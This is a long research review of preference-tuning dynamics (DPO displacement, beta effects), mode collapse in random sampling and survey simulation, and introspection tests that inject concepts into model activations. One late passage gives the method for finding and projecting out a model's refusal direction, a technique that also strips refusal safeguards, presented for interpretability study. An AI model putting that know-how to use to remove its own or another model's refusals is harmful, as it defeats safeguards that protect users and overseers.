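
Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, find that when training pushes down one output, the probability it loses often goes to the output that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. It arises because pushing down one output raises the scores of all the others, each in proportion to its current probability.

Suppose a model's next word can open a direct answer (90%), a clarifying question (8%) or a refusal (2%). Treat these as three separate labels and take one step of size 1 that only pushes a label down:

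| | Direct answer | Question | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| After pushing down the refusal | 95.9% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| After pushing down the direct answer | 88.4% | 9.4% | 2.2% |

Lowering the probability of the refusal more than halves the rate at which the model asks questions, even though the step didn't target questions, while lowering the probability of the direct answer raises that rate. The damage is therefore greatest when the rejected response was already unlikely, as is often the case when another model wrote it. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments on fixed datasets, every response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones.

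This mechanism would entrench an existing default, but it does not explain every case. In the refusal experiment, probability moved from the common behaviour to the rarer one. Ren and Sutherland prove their result for a single choice among separate labels, but in a language model, one update also alters representations that many responses share. CHES is meant to measure this effect.

Shared parameters can stop a model from learning what the preference data ask for, even if the optimiser finds the lowest possible DPO loss. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the standard derivation assumes a model that can represent every possible probability distribution. Real models have far too few parameters to do this. If the model cannot express the true rewards, DPO finds a compromise that depends on how often each pair of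 responses appears in the data.

Their example has three responses, which can stand for a careful itinerary with reward 2, a clarifying question with reward 3 and a careless itinerary with reward 1. The model has a single parameter θ and assigns them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. At θ = 0, all three are equally likely, so the average reward is 2. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the two itineraries. The model can favour the careful one only by raising θ, which also makes the question less likely. At θ = 0.5, the question's probability has fallen from 33% to 19%, and the average reward has fallen to about 1.88.

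No preference in the data counted against asking, and neither more data nor better optimisation would help with the same mix of comparisons. A language model is far more flexible than this one-parameter example, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a version of DPO with extra variables to compensate for the mismatch, and it matched held-out human preferences better than ordinary DPO did.

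### What happens when β changes

In the objective, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model. In a real training run it may not, because β also multiplies the slope of the loss. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this by assuming that training effectively stops once a pair's slope falls below some small value τ. Setting β · σ(−β(m + c)) equal to τ gives the improvement at which training stops:

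m + c = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the slope is too small from the start and the model hardly changes. The improvement peaks when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β rises further. In experiments with Qwen3-4B, the trained model ended up further from the reference model at β = 0.002 than at either 0.0005 or 0.01. The effect is clearest with plain gradient descent, and commonly used adaptive optimisers partly hide it.

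The loss is also a poor guide to which β is best. Kruzhilov trained two models with different values of β and different learning rates, and their validation losses were nearly identical. But one model's KL divergence from the reference model was about three times the other's, and their win rates on a standard chat benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports more abrupt effects. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter base models with 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1. He treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preference data. In the objective, a larger β has the opposite role, but Kruzhilov's analysis shows how it can strengthen that pressure in a short run. After each run, Pollanen measured how much higher a probability the model assigned to correct answers than to incorrect ones on a few fixed test questions.

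For Mistral-7B, the score on logic questions was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and negative at the other ten values, including 0.009. But the positive scores were small, and near the edges of this range a different random seed could reverse the sign. Qwen-1.5-7B's score changed smoothly over the same range, and LLaMA-2-7B's hardly changed.

Pollanen also reports hysteresis, meaning that the result depends on the path training took as well as on the final setting. Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 had an average logic score of +0.29, while those trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12. But the second group trained for twice as long, and no group trained for 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training alone might account for the lower score.

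He warns that a larger preference margin, the quantity that DPO tries to increase, can accompany a lower logic score. Across the 13 runs with LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the two was −0.91. In Mistral-7B it was +0.27, so the relationship is not general. The −0.91 reflects how consistently LLaMA-2-7B's logic score fell as the margin grew, but the score was nearly flat, so the drop was small.

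The logic score comes from only three questions. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was highest at β = 0.02, where the logic score was slightly negative, so it is doubtful that the three questions measured reasoning in general. The study gives developers a reason to test abilities separately when they choose β, but it is weak evidence that DPO damages reasoning or that the damage is permanent.

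### Fresh samples, filtered pairs and newer losses

Training on the model's own responses should reduce squeezing, because the rejected response is then less likely to be one the model would almost never write. Tang and colleagues found that, on all four datasets, models trained online wrote better responses than models trained offline at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Offline training also improved when its data resembled the starting model's own output. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a remedy that takes less compute, which is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO to make the rejected ones more probable.

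Fresh samples do not fully solve the problem. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, refusal rates fell sharply even though the models had written both responses in every pair before training began. A related problem occurs even when sampling continues throughout training.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) looks for displacement in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method widely used for mathematics and coding. GRPO samples several answers to a question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. For each question separately, the researchers applied one update and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. Some became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. The worst cases tended to involve wrong answers that were nearly right, or right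 answers in the wrong format, so the update penalised steps that the correct answers also contained.

When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties that lower a response's probability, correct answers gained much more probability than with ordinary GRPO, but average performance on mathematics tests was 1.3% lower. Reducing the penalty only on the most harmful tokens worked better than either method. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also suggests that learning from rejected responses may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT. Lowering a response's probability is therefore useful, but it is difficult to do without also making good responses less likely.

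Filtering the data can help. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals by less. The filter tended to keep pairs of one refusal and one compliant response. For clarifying questions, a similar filter might keep the rare pairs in which one response asks a question and the other answers.

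This advice seems to conflict with the case for pairs that differ in only one respect, since the model may represent the two responses in such a pair very similarly. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that their lightly revised pairs helped far more with an objective that raises the preferred response's probability than with DPO. This suggests that similar pairs may be most useful when the loss keeps that probability from falling.

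Recent work also questions whether developers should discard difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that handling these pairs differently during training gives better results than two established changes to the DPO loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses such pairs only to indicate which direction is better, without optimising the usual loss on them.

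Displacement still occurs in newer experiments, though some reports use the term loosely. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found that DPO's implicit reward for preferred responses rose and then declined to about +2, while its reward for rejected responses fell to −25. A positive reward means that the preferred responses were still more probable than under the reference model, so they had lost only part of an earlier gain. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links a more serious form of displacement to training collapse in agents that use search tools.

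Researchers are still redesigning the loss to prevent displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a different measure of distance, which reduced displacement and remained competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead adds a correction that acts mainly on very unlikely tokens. The most detailed experiments on these effects used open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effects in the much longer training of a leading commercial model is unknown.

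*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) tests a failure that matters particularly for behaviour that is right on some prompts and wrong on others. Training a model to reject a response on one prompt can also make that response less likely on another prompt where it would be correct, because the same parameters serve both. The study therefore added 282 reverse pairs, in which the formerly rejected response is the better one for a different prompt. The model then ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly on held-out prompts of this kind, compared with 32.9% when the researchers reversed the requirements mechanically. Repeating 282 of the original pairs made no difference.

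Clarifying questions fit this pattern. A model could become less likely to ask about a missing destination if its preference data penalise needless questions on clear requests but include few ambiguous requests where the preferred response asks a question.

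## Why does a model that can describe a range of answers keep giving one?

Random choice is a cleaner test than clarifying questions because its intended behaviour is an exact set of probabilities, while people can disagree about when a model should ask for clarification. If users in many separate conversations ask for heads or tails with equal chances, the model should answer heads in about half of them.

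In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran tests of this kind, mainly on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They made 200 separate calls for each prompt, so the model never saw its earlier answers. They set the temperature to 1, so the software drew each token with the probability the model gave it. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls and used only 15 of the hundred numbers. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

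The researchers then told GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It chose A all 200 times. When they swapped the probabilities, it chose B all 200 times. The model was evidently using the instruction, but only to find the more likely option. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

### How far the answers are from the target

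Jang and colleagues measured the error with total-variation distance. For a target distribution P and an observed distribution Q, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible answers. The distance is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have no answers in common. For a 70/30 target and a model that always picks A, it is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. For five equally likely options and a model that always picks the same one, it is 0.8, so always giving one answer produces a larger distance for some targets than for others.

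The main comparison used five targets: a fair coin, the 70/30 choice and three distributions over five options. Eight prompts asked for one draw per call. Some told the model about its past bias, showed it 20 example draws or took it through the reasoning step by step. The mean error was at least 0.43 with all eight. Two other prompts asked for a description, one as a list of 20 draws and the other as stated probabilities, and the mean error with each was 0.03.

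One of the eight sampling prompts shows that the process breaks down when the model picks a random number. The prompt told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and then look up which answer that number stood for. On the 70/30 task, any number up to 0.70 meant A. The model applied this rule correctly every time, but it never wrote a number above 0.65, so it always answered A.

Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. On the 70/30 task, the log-probability of A was 14.75 higher than that of B, or odds of about 2.5 million to one. Sampling divides this gap by the temperature, so OpenAI's maximum of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,600 to one. Reaching 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also traces the lack of variety in 14 models to the token probabilities, and not only to how the software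 samples from them.

Later models vary in how badly they fail. When Jang and colleagues tested five other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. Across the five models and the five targets, the sampling error exceeded 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, while the error of the lists never exceeded 0.05.

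The failure can weaken security in practice. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to protect four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability. Against a truly random inspector, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who learned the models' habits and attacked the server they inspected least would succeed at least 96.6% of the time.

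### A harder test of what the model knows

The prompts in these experiments generally gave the target distribution, so describing it took little more than repeating a few numbers. Jang and colleagues' work on opinion surveys tests knowledge better because the model had to estimate the distribution itself.

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They give each call a persona, such as a certain age, education and political party, and count the answers. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o for 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using 100 personas per question. The average distance from the real results was 0.46. When they instead asked the model, in one call and without a persona, what share of people would choose each answer, the distance fell to 0.22.

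Personas matched to the people who had answered each question still gave an error of 0.48, so badly chosen personas do not explain the difference. Describing was more accurate even on the 25 questions the model described worst, with an error of 0.34 against 0.49 for the persona answers, so its advantage was not limited to questions where the model knew the public's views well. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tasks from behavioural science, also finds that stated distributions tend to be more accurate than those built from repeated individual answers.

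A persona defined by six characteristics fits many people, who often disagree, so repeating one answer can misrepresent them, even though a single real person asked the same question 50 times might well give the same answer. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeats for 57 of the 100 combinations of persona and question checked. Shuffling the answer options and varying the wording and layout between calls reduced the error across the full survey from 0.46 to 0.36, so small changes in the prompt were often enough to change the answer.

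### How a preference for familiar text narrows the choice

Preference data could produce this habit even if raters had no objection to variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour text that sounds familiar, which they call typicality bias. As a measure of familiarity, they use the log-probability that a base model gives a response. Their reward model is

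r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how well the response serves the user, α is the weight raters give to familiarity, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters tend to choose the more familiar of two equally useful responses.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the response that was more probable under a base model was also rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with another base model. Correctness is only one part of usefulness, so some of this apparent bias could reflect real advantages, such as clearer writing.

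The effect on the tuned model follows from the KL-regularised solution, in which tuning multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). The familiarity term contributes a factor of exp(α · log π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers of π_ref gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two answers are equally good and the reference model gives them 60% and 40%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, and the split becomes about 94/6. With β = 0.5, γ is 2.14 and the split is about 70/30. Raters who care only slightly about familiarity can therefore make one of two equally good answers rare.

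These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The two measures are the same for a one-token answer such as "heads", but for two 40-token jokes, the gap between their averages is a fortieth of the gap between their totals. If raters respond to the average, the same α and β would move a 60/40 split only to about 61/39.

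The derivation also uses the base model both to measure familiarity and as the starting point for preference tuning, but preference tuning usually starts from a model that has already had SFT. If SFT has changed which answers are likely, the tuned model will not simply be a sharper version of the base model.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes with a probability for each, and can then pick one at random. The reasoning is that a tuned model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. When asked for one joke, it gives a stock joke, but a typical reply to a request for a distribution should contain several different jokes.

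In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method raised a measure of diversity in meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under direct prompting. Human raters scored how dissimilar two outputs were on a four-point scale, and the average rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. But asking for several jokes without probabilities already gave 2.93, so most of the improvement in jokes came from asking for more than one. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where asking for several without them gave only 2.07.

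The basic version of the prompt lowered the quality of creative writing somewhat, and more so in smaller models. On factual questions with many valid answers, nearly all the answers were still correct.

The researchers also tested verbalized sampling on the poem task with successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while with verbalized sampling it stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, verbalized sampling therefore retained about two thirds of the base model's diversity, and direct prompting retained less than a quarter.

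### How much of the narrowing comes from preference tuning?

In Tulu 3, the larger drop came before the model had seen any preference data, so typicality bias among raters cannot account for it. Jang and colleagues' comparisons of base and tuned models also point to more than one cause. These are the mean sampling errors across five targets:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
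| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's error more than doubled after tuning, even though its developers describe that tuning as SFT without RLHF. The base models also sampled poorly, and all three failed on both targets with five unequal options. But tuning reduced Llama's error on the 70/30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02, so it does not make every task worse.

In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DPO added 0.090, slightly more than the 0.085 added by SFT. Each stage started from the result of the one before, so these figures do not measure what DPO would have done to the base model directly.

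In another test, the researchers subtracted the base model's parameters from the tuned model's and added varying amounts of the difference to the base model. They used the same prompt format throughout, so only the parameters changed. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 with none of the update to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125%. For OLMo-2, the figures were 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410. This is good evidence that tuning makes sampling worse. But the OLMo-2 update covered only SFT, and the Qwen update combined all the stages of tuning, so the test does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

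More training does not necessarily cause the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining, mainly for programming, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the original base model's.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, suggest that SFT and preference tuning narrow a model's answers in different ways. They gave OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 models 15 random-choice tasks, each with 100 opening phrases. The base models' favourite answers varied widely with the phrase. After SFT, the distribution of answers was nearly the same for every phrase, and it closely resembled one that the base model had produced for at least one phrase. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly made that distribution's most likely answers even more likely.

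Typicality bias is a better explanation for the later sharpening than for the initial choice of favourites. Sharpening can make a favourite more dominant without changing the order of the options. In Gu and colleagues' measurements, the OLMo 3 base model's most likely random digit was 4, at 13.6%, just ahead of 3 at 13.2%. In the tuned reasoning model, 3 rose to 69.4% and 4 fell to 4.4%. Something other than sharpening the base model's preferences must have changed the order, and SFT is an obvious candidate.

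The stage that reduces diversity most also depends on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared several versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The reasoning version, whose SFT data came from two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in meaning during SFT and another 4% during DPO. The version for ordinary conversation, which had more varied SFT data, lost 38% during SFT and another 23% during DPO. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93%.

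Losing some of that diversity did not hurt users. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on one programming benchmark, so most of it came from the model making fewer distinct mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained.

### When tuned models are too varied

Tuning can also leave a model with too much variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people by how often two independent answers to the same question match. This collision probability is the sum of p(x)² over all answers, where p(x) is the probability of answer x. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. The model repeats itself too much if the ratio is above 1, and its answers are too varied if it is below 1.

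On three large opinion surveys, three of the four tuned models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level. On programming problems, where the researchers compared program structure rather than exact matches, both Gemma models were too repetitive and both Qwen models were too varied. It is therefore too strong to say that tuning generally makes models repetitive, at least when the standard is human variety on a particular task.

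Fine-tuning on human answers corrected errors in both directions. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could increase the error. For example, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. SFT can thus reduce or restore variety, depending on whether there are enough examples and whether they reflect the full range of answers.

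A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the model gives the right answers at the right rates. A 70/30 split and a 30/70 split both have a collision probability of 0.58, so a model could match the variety of the public's answers while swapping the majority and minority views.

Training on artificial distributions can also help. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from named mathematical distributions. Sampling error on distributions outside the training set typically fell to between a quarter and a half of its original level. The benefit often carried over to open-ended requests, such as naming a random city. With the better of two versions of the training, the share of distinct answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 11% to 49%. Arithmetic reasoning often got worse, possibly because the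 training rewarded short answers without working.

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of reward for this purpose, because no single answer to "flip a coin" is better than another. If every answer in a group receives the same score for the group's overall balance, GRPO subtracts the average and no signal remains. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, instead reward each answer by

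2 × (target probability − share of the other answers in the group that match it)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, but the other answers are 90% A and 10% B. An answer of B then earns +0.4 and an answer of A earns −0.4, so training makes B more likely until the shares match the target.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small tuned model, this training removed 79% of the error beyond what chance would produce on most of the training distributions. On types of distribution the model had not trained on, it removed 36%, compared with 19% for the best method without training. The training hardly changed the model's general knowledge or instruction following. Supervised training on the same target probabilities fitted the training distributions more closely, but it lowered a general knowledge score by 10 percentage points and an instruction-following score by 23.

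### Are describing and sampling the same ability?

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and separate software makes the random draw. The model must give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3 to sample a 70/30 split in one word, but it can describe the split by putting almost all its probability on the token "70". Describing a distribution has a right answer, so a model that always gives its most likely answer can do it perfectly, but when asked to sample from this split, it will answer A every time.

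Describing a distribution and sampling from it are different tasks, just as recognising an ambiguous question is different from asking about it, so the difference between errors of 0.43 and 0.03 is not a default gap. The tuned model can evidently still describe the distribution, but that does not show that it could already sample from it.

This objection also applies to lists, even though they contain actual draws, because GPT-4o arranged the items to fit the proportions instead of drawing them independently. Jang and colleagues found that it put the 20 items in nearly the same order each time and tended to alternate heads and tails for a fair coin. When they asked for a list of one item, the error returned to at least 0.30 on every task they tried.

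Lists are also less reliable on harder targets. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions with strict statistical tests. When the models produced many numbers in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. When each number was requested separately, 10 of the 11 models passed none of the tests.

Describing a distribution can itself involve more than one skill. Arabi and colleagues' small model could usually name a distribution and its parameters correctly, but the probabilities it wrote out for each outcome were as inaccurate as its samples. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a study of travel choices, also reports large differences between the destinations Llama-3.3-70B picked one at a time and the probabilities it stated. The study interprets the single picks as the model's best guess and the stated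 probabilities as its beliefs.

To separate knowing a distribution from producing randomness, Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt. Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more could then convert it into a choice from ten digits or a draw from a bell curve, and the results passed statistical tests. The models knew the distribution and how to sample from it with a random number, but could not reliably produce that number themselves. Supplying it provides the missing part of the skill, as the dictionary does in the translation example.

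A fairer test would supply no outside randomness. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* prompts the model to write a random string of characters and then work out its answer from that string. The company reports much less bias across many models, and results close to true random sampling with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. A long string may work better than a single number because it combines small amounts of chance from many tokens.

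By the definition used here, a model that samples well with this prompt has the ability but does not use it by default. That conclusion does not extend to every model, because Baldelli and colleagues found the method unreliable across the models they tested, and Gu and colleagues found that models asked to invent their own random seed favoured certain seeds. GPT-4o failed similarly when it had to think of a number between 0 and 1, so its accurate descriptions are not enough to show that it had an unused ability to sample.

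## Can preference tuning create an ability and hide it at the same time?

In the cases described so far, preference tuning neglected or narrowed an ability that the model plausibly already had. Tests of whether a model can report interference with its own internal activity suggest that tuning can also create an ability while hiding it. Tuned models can pass these tests, which base models fail, but on most trials they answer that nothing has happened.

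### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with a method he calls concept injection. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, known as activations. To get a vector for "bread", the researcher records the activations at one layer for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for prompts about other words. He then adds the vector to the activations at that layer while the model works on a different prompt:

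h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the original activation, v is the vector for bread, and α is the strength of the injection. This is a form of steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. A strong enough injection makes the model talk about bread.

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The wording is the same with and without an injection, so the model cannot infer the answer from the text.

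Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used this test to study several open models, mainly Google's Gemma3-27B. They calculated four rates:

- **Detection rate:** how often the model reports an injection when there was one.
- **False-positive rate:** how often it reports an injection when there was none.
- **Introspection rate:** how often, after an injection, it both reports it and names the right concept.
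- **Forced identification rate:** how often, after an injection, it names the right concept when the researchers have already written "yes" for it.

The useful measure is discrimination, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, because a model that always answers yes would score 100% on detection alone.

In forced identification, the researchers start the model's answer with a prefill, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", and let the model continue. On a sample of 100 concepts, Gemma reported an injection in 39.5% of trials, but with the prefill it named the concept in 57.7%. It could therefore sometimes name a concept whose injection it would have denied. But naming is easier than detection, because injecting a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model could finish the sentence correctly without detecting anything unusual.

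### The ability appears after pretraining

At the same layer and at strengths up to 4, the base version of Gemma reported an injection in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials that had one and 42.3% of trials that did not. The tuned version detected 38.2% of injections at strength 4, averaged over 500 concepts, with no false positives. The two versions therefore answered yes about equally often after an injection, but the tuned version no longer did so when there was none. Lindsey similarly found that base versions of Claude had fairly high false-positive rates and no net success.

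Gemma's detection rate varied by concept, from 100% for garlic to 0% for silk. Whether it gave false positives depended on details of the prompt. It gave none when trials were numbered 1 to 10, but the label "Trial 30" reliably led it to report a thought about apples.

Macar and colleagues tested the released versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from each training stage to find out which stage matters. The base and SFT versions often reported injections that had not happened. The DPO version was the first with both a near-zero false-positive rate and a moderate detection rate.

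The researchers then trained the SFT version further on 5,000 preference pairs, changing one part of the method at a time. These are the main results, along with those for the released versions:

| Version or training method | Discrimination (percentage points) | Introspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released SFT version | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Released DPO version | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
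| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| A different contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO with winners and losers shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with winners and losers reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| SFT on preferred responses | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on preferred responses, with a KL penalty | −15.6 | 4.8% |

Training on good responses alone did not produce discrimination, even with a KL penalty. Two different losses that contrast a preferred response with a rejected one both produced it. The preference labels also had to be consistently correct. Shuffling them removed the benefit, and reversing them made discrimination worse than in the SFT version. Applying DPO directly to the base model, without SFT, gave a gain of 8.4 points.

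The introspection rates can mislead without the false-positive rates. The model trained with SFT on preferred responses had a higher introspection rate than the released DPO version, but it also reported injections more often on control trials than on real ones. The scoring may help explain why discrimination can fall below zero, because the judge counted only coherent answers as detections and an injection can garble a model's answer.

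It is unclear what the model learned from these pairs. They came from a general-purpose dataset, and removing any one of its eight subject areas, including safety, still left discrimination at +8.3 to +14.2 points. The preferred responses may have contained fewer unfounded claims and so taught the model not to report an injection without evidence, but the experiments did not test this.

DPO also accounts for less of the result in Gemma. The best of three DPO runs on the base model reached only +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's tuned model, so Google's training must have included something those runs did not reproduce.

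### Removing the refusal direction

Macar and colleagues suspected that tuned models could detect more injections than they reported, because training to refuse some requests had also taught them to deny having thoughts. Earlier research had found that refusals depend largely on one direction in a model's activations. Researchers find it by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. They can then remove it at each layer:

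h′ = h − w · (h · r / ‖r‖²) · r

Here r is the refusal direction, and w sets how much of the original activation's component along r to remove. Setting w = 1 removes all of it.

In Gemma, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and the introspection rate from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. These trials used a strength of 2 instead of 4 because the altered model became less coherent at higher strengths, so the starting rate is lower than the 38.2% reported earlier.

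The altered model might have gained better evidence of injections, or it might have needed less evidence to answer yes. Signal detection theory offers a rough way to compare these explanations. It assumes that each trial gives the model some amount of evidence, and that the model answers yes when that amount passes a threshold. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width with and without an injection, yes rates of 63.8% with an injection and 7.3% without one put the centres of the curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart.

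Raising the threshold until detection falls to 10.8%, without moving the curves, lowers the false-positive rate to about 0.1%, which could easily appear as zero in an experiment. The original model may therefore have had equally good evidence but a much stricter threshold. The base model's detection and false-positive rates are nearly equal, so its curves overlap almost completely and no threshold would make its answers useful.

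This calculation shows only that a change in threshold could explain the result. Macar and colleagues found signs that the altered model also used somewhat different internal evidence.

They tested the role of denial in a second way, by giving tuned models more DPO training on about 1,000 preference pairs. In some datasets, the preferred responses affirmed having inner states, or some functional equivalent, and the rejected ones denied it. Training on these pairs raised detection in most of the five models tested and kept false positives near zero. Pairs favouring an emotional style greatly increased false positives, and pairs favouring tentative wording had no clear effect. The improvement therefore seems to come from countering denial rather than from more expressive writing.

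A third intervention added one vector to Gemma's activations on every trial. The researchers trained it on 8,000 examples of correct answers covering 400 concepts. On 100 other concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the introspection rate by 54.7 points, with no false positives. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, which raised its detection of unfamiliar concepts from 7.9% to 95.5%. Because both methods train on the task itself, they may teach part of the ability as well as reveal it.

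The best evidence that preference tuning creates the ability comes from a different model than the best evidence that tuning hides it. In OLMo, DPO clearly produced discrimination, but removing the refusal direction brought a negligible average gain at strength 2 and a gain of 14.6 points at the best setting. Removing the refusal direction helped Gemma a great deal, but DPO alone produced little discrimination in that model. The experiments also did not identify which training stage led Gemma to deny injections, and developers can teach refusals through SFT as well. So it is fairly well established that post-training as a whole can both create and hide an ability, but less certain that preference tuning does both in the same model.

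### The circuit behind the default "no"

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to study how Gemma reaches its answer. These tools break a layer's computation into many simpler components called features. About 200 of the features, which they call gates, strongly promote the answer "No". The typical gate is most active without an injection and less active when an injection pushes the activations far in either direction. Many gates are also active in ordinary text, just before the word "no".

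Other features, called evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they are most common in the layers just after the injection. Some respond to particular concepts and others to many. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to "granite". Together, evidence carriers suppress the gates, which weakens the default "no" and lets the model report an injection.

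The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they reset the gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the model still had much of the information about the concept but seldom reported an injection. When they set the gates to their injection levels on trials without an injection, the model reported one up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

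That gate responds to injections much more weakly in the base model, which suggests that later training developed it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers analyzed both models with transcoders trained on the tuned one. In a separate test that did not need transcoders, replacing the output of one part of layer 45 with its normal value cut detection in the tuned model from 39.0% to 24.2%. No single layer had a comparable role in the base model.

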